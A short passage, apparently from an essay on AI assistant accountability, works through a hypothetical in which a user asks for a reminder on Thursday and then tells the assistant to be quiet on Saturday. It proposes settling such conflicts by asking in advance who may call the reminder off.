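Then Ana herself, with a glass in her hand, tells it to be quiet. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, the assistant should obey, because it made the promise to her. But she asked for the reminder because she expected to feel like this on Saturday. An assistant that is answerable to Ana still has to decide whether to answer to her as she was on Thursday or as she is now, and threatening it with a penalty wouldn't help it decide.

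The assistant could have asked Ana on Thursday who could call off the reminder. She might have said that she could do so whenever she liked, or that only her sister could. If she chose her sister, the assistant would have someone to ask, and if Ana was annoyed on Sunday, she could complain to her sister, who could explain herself.
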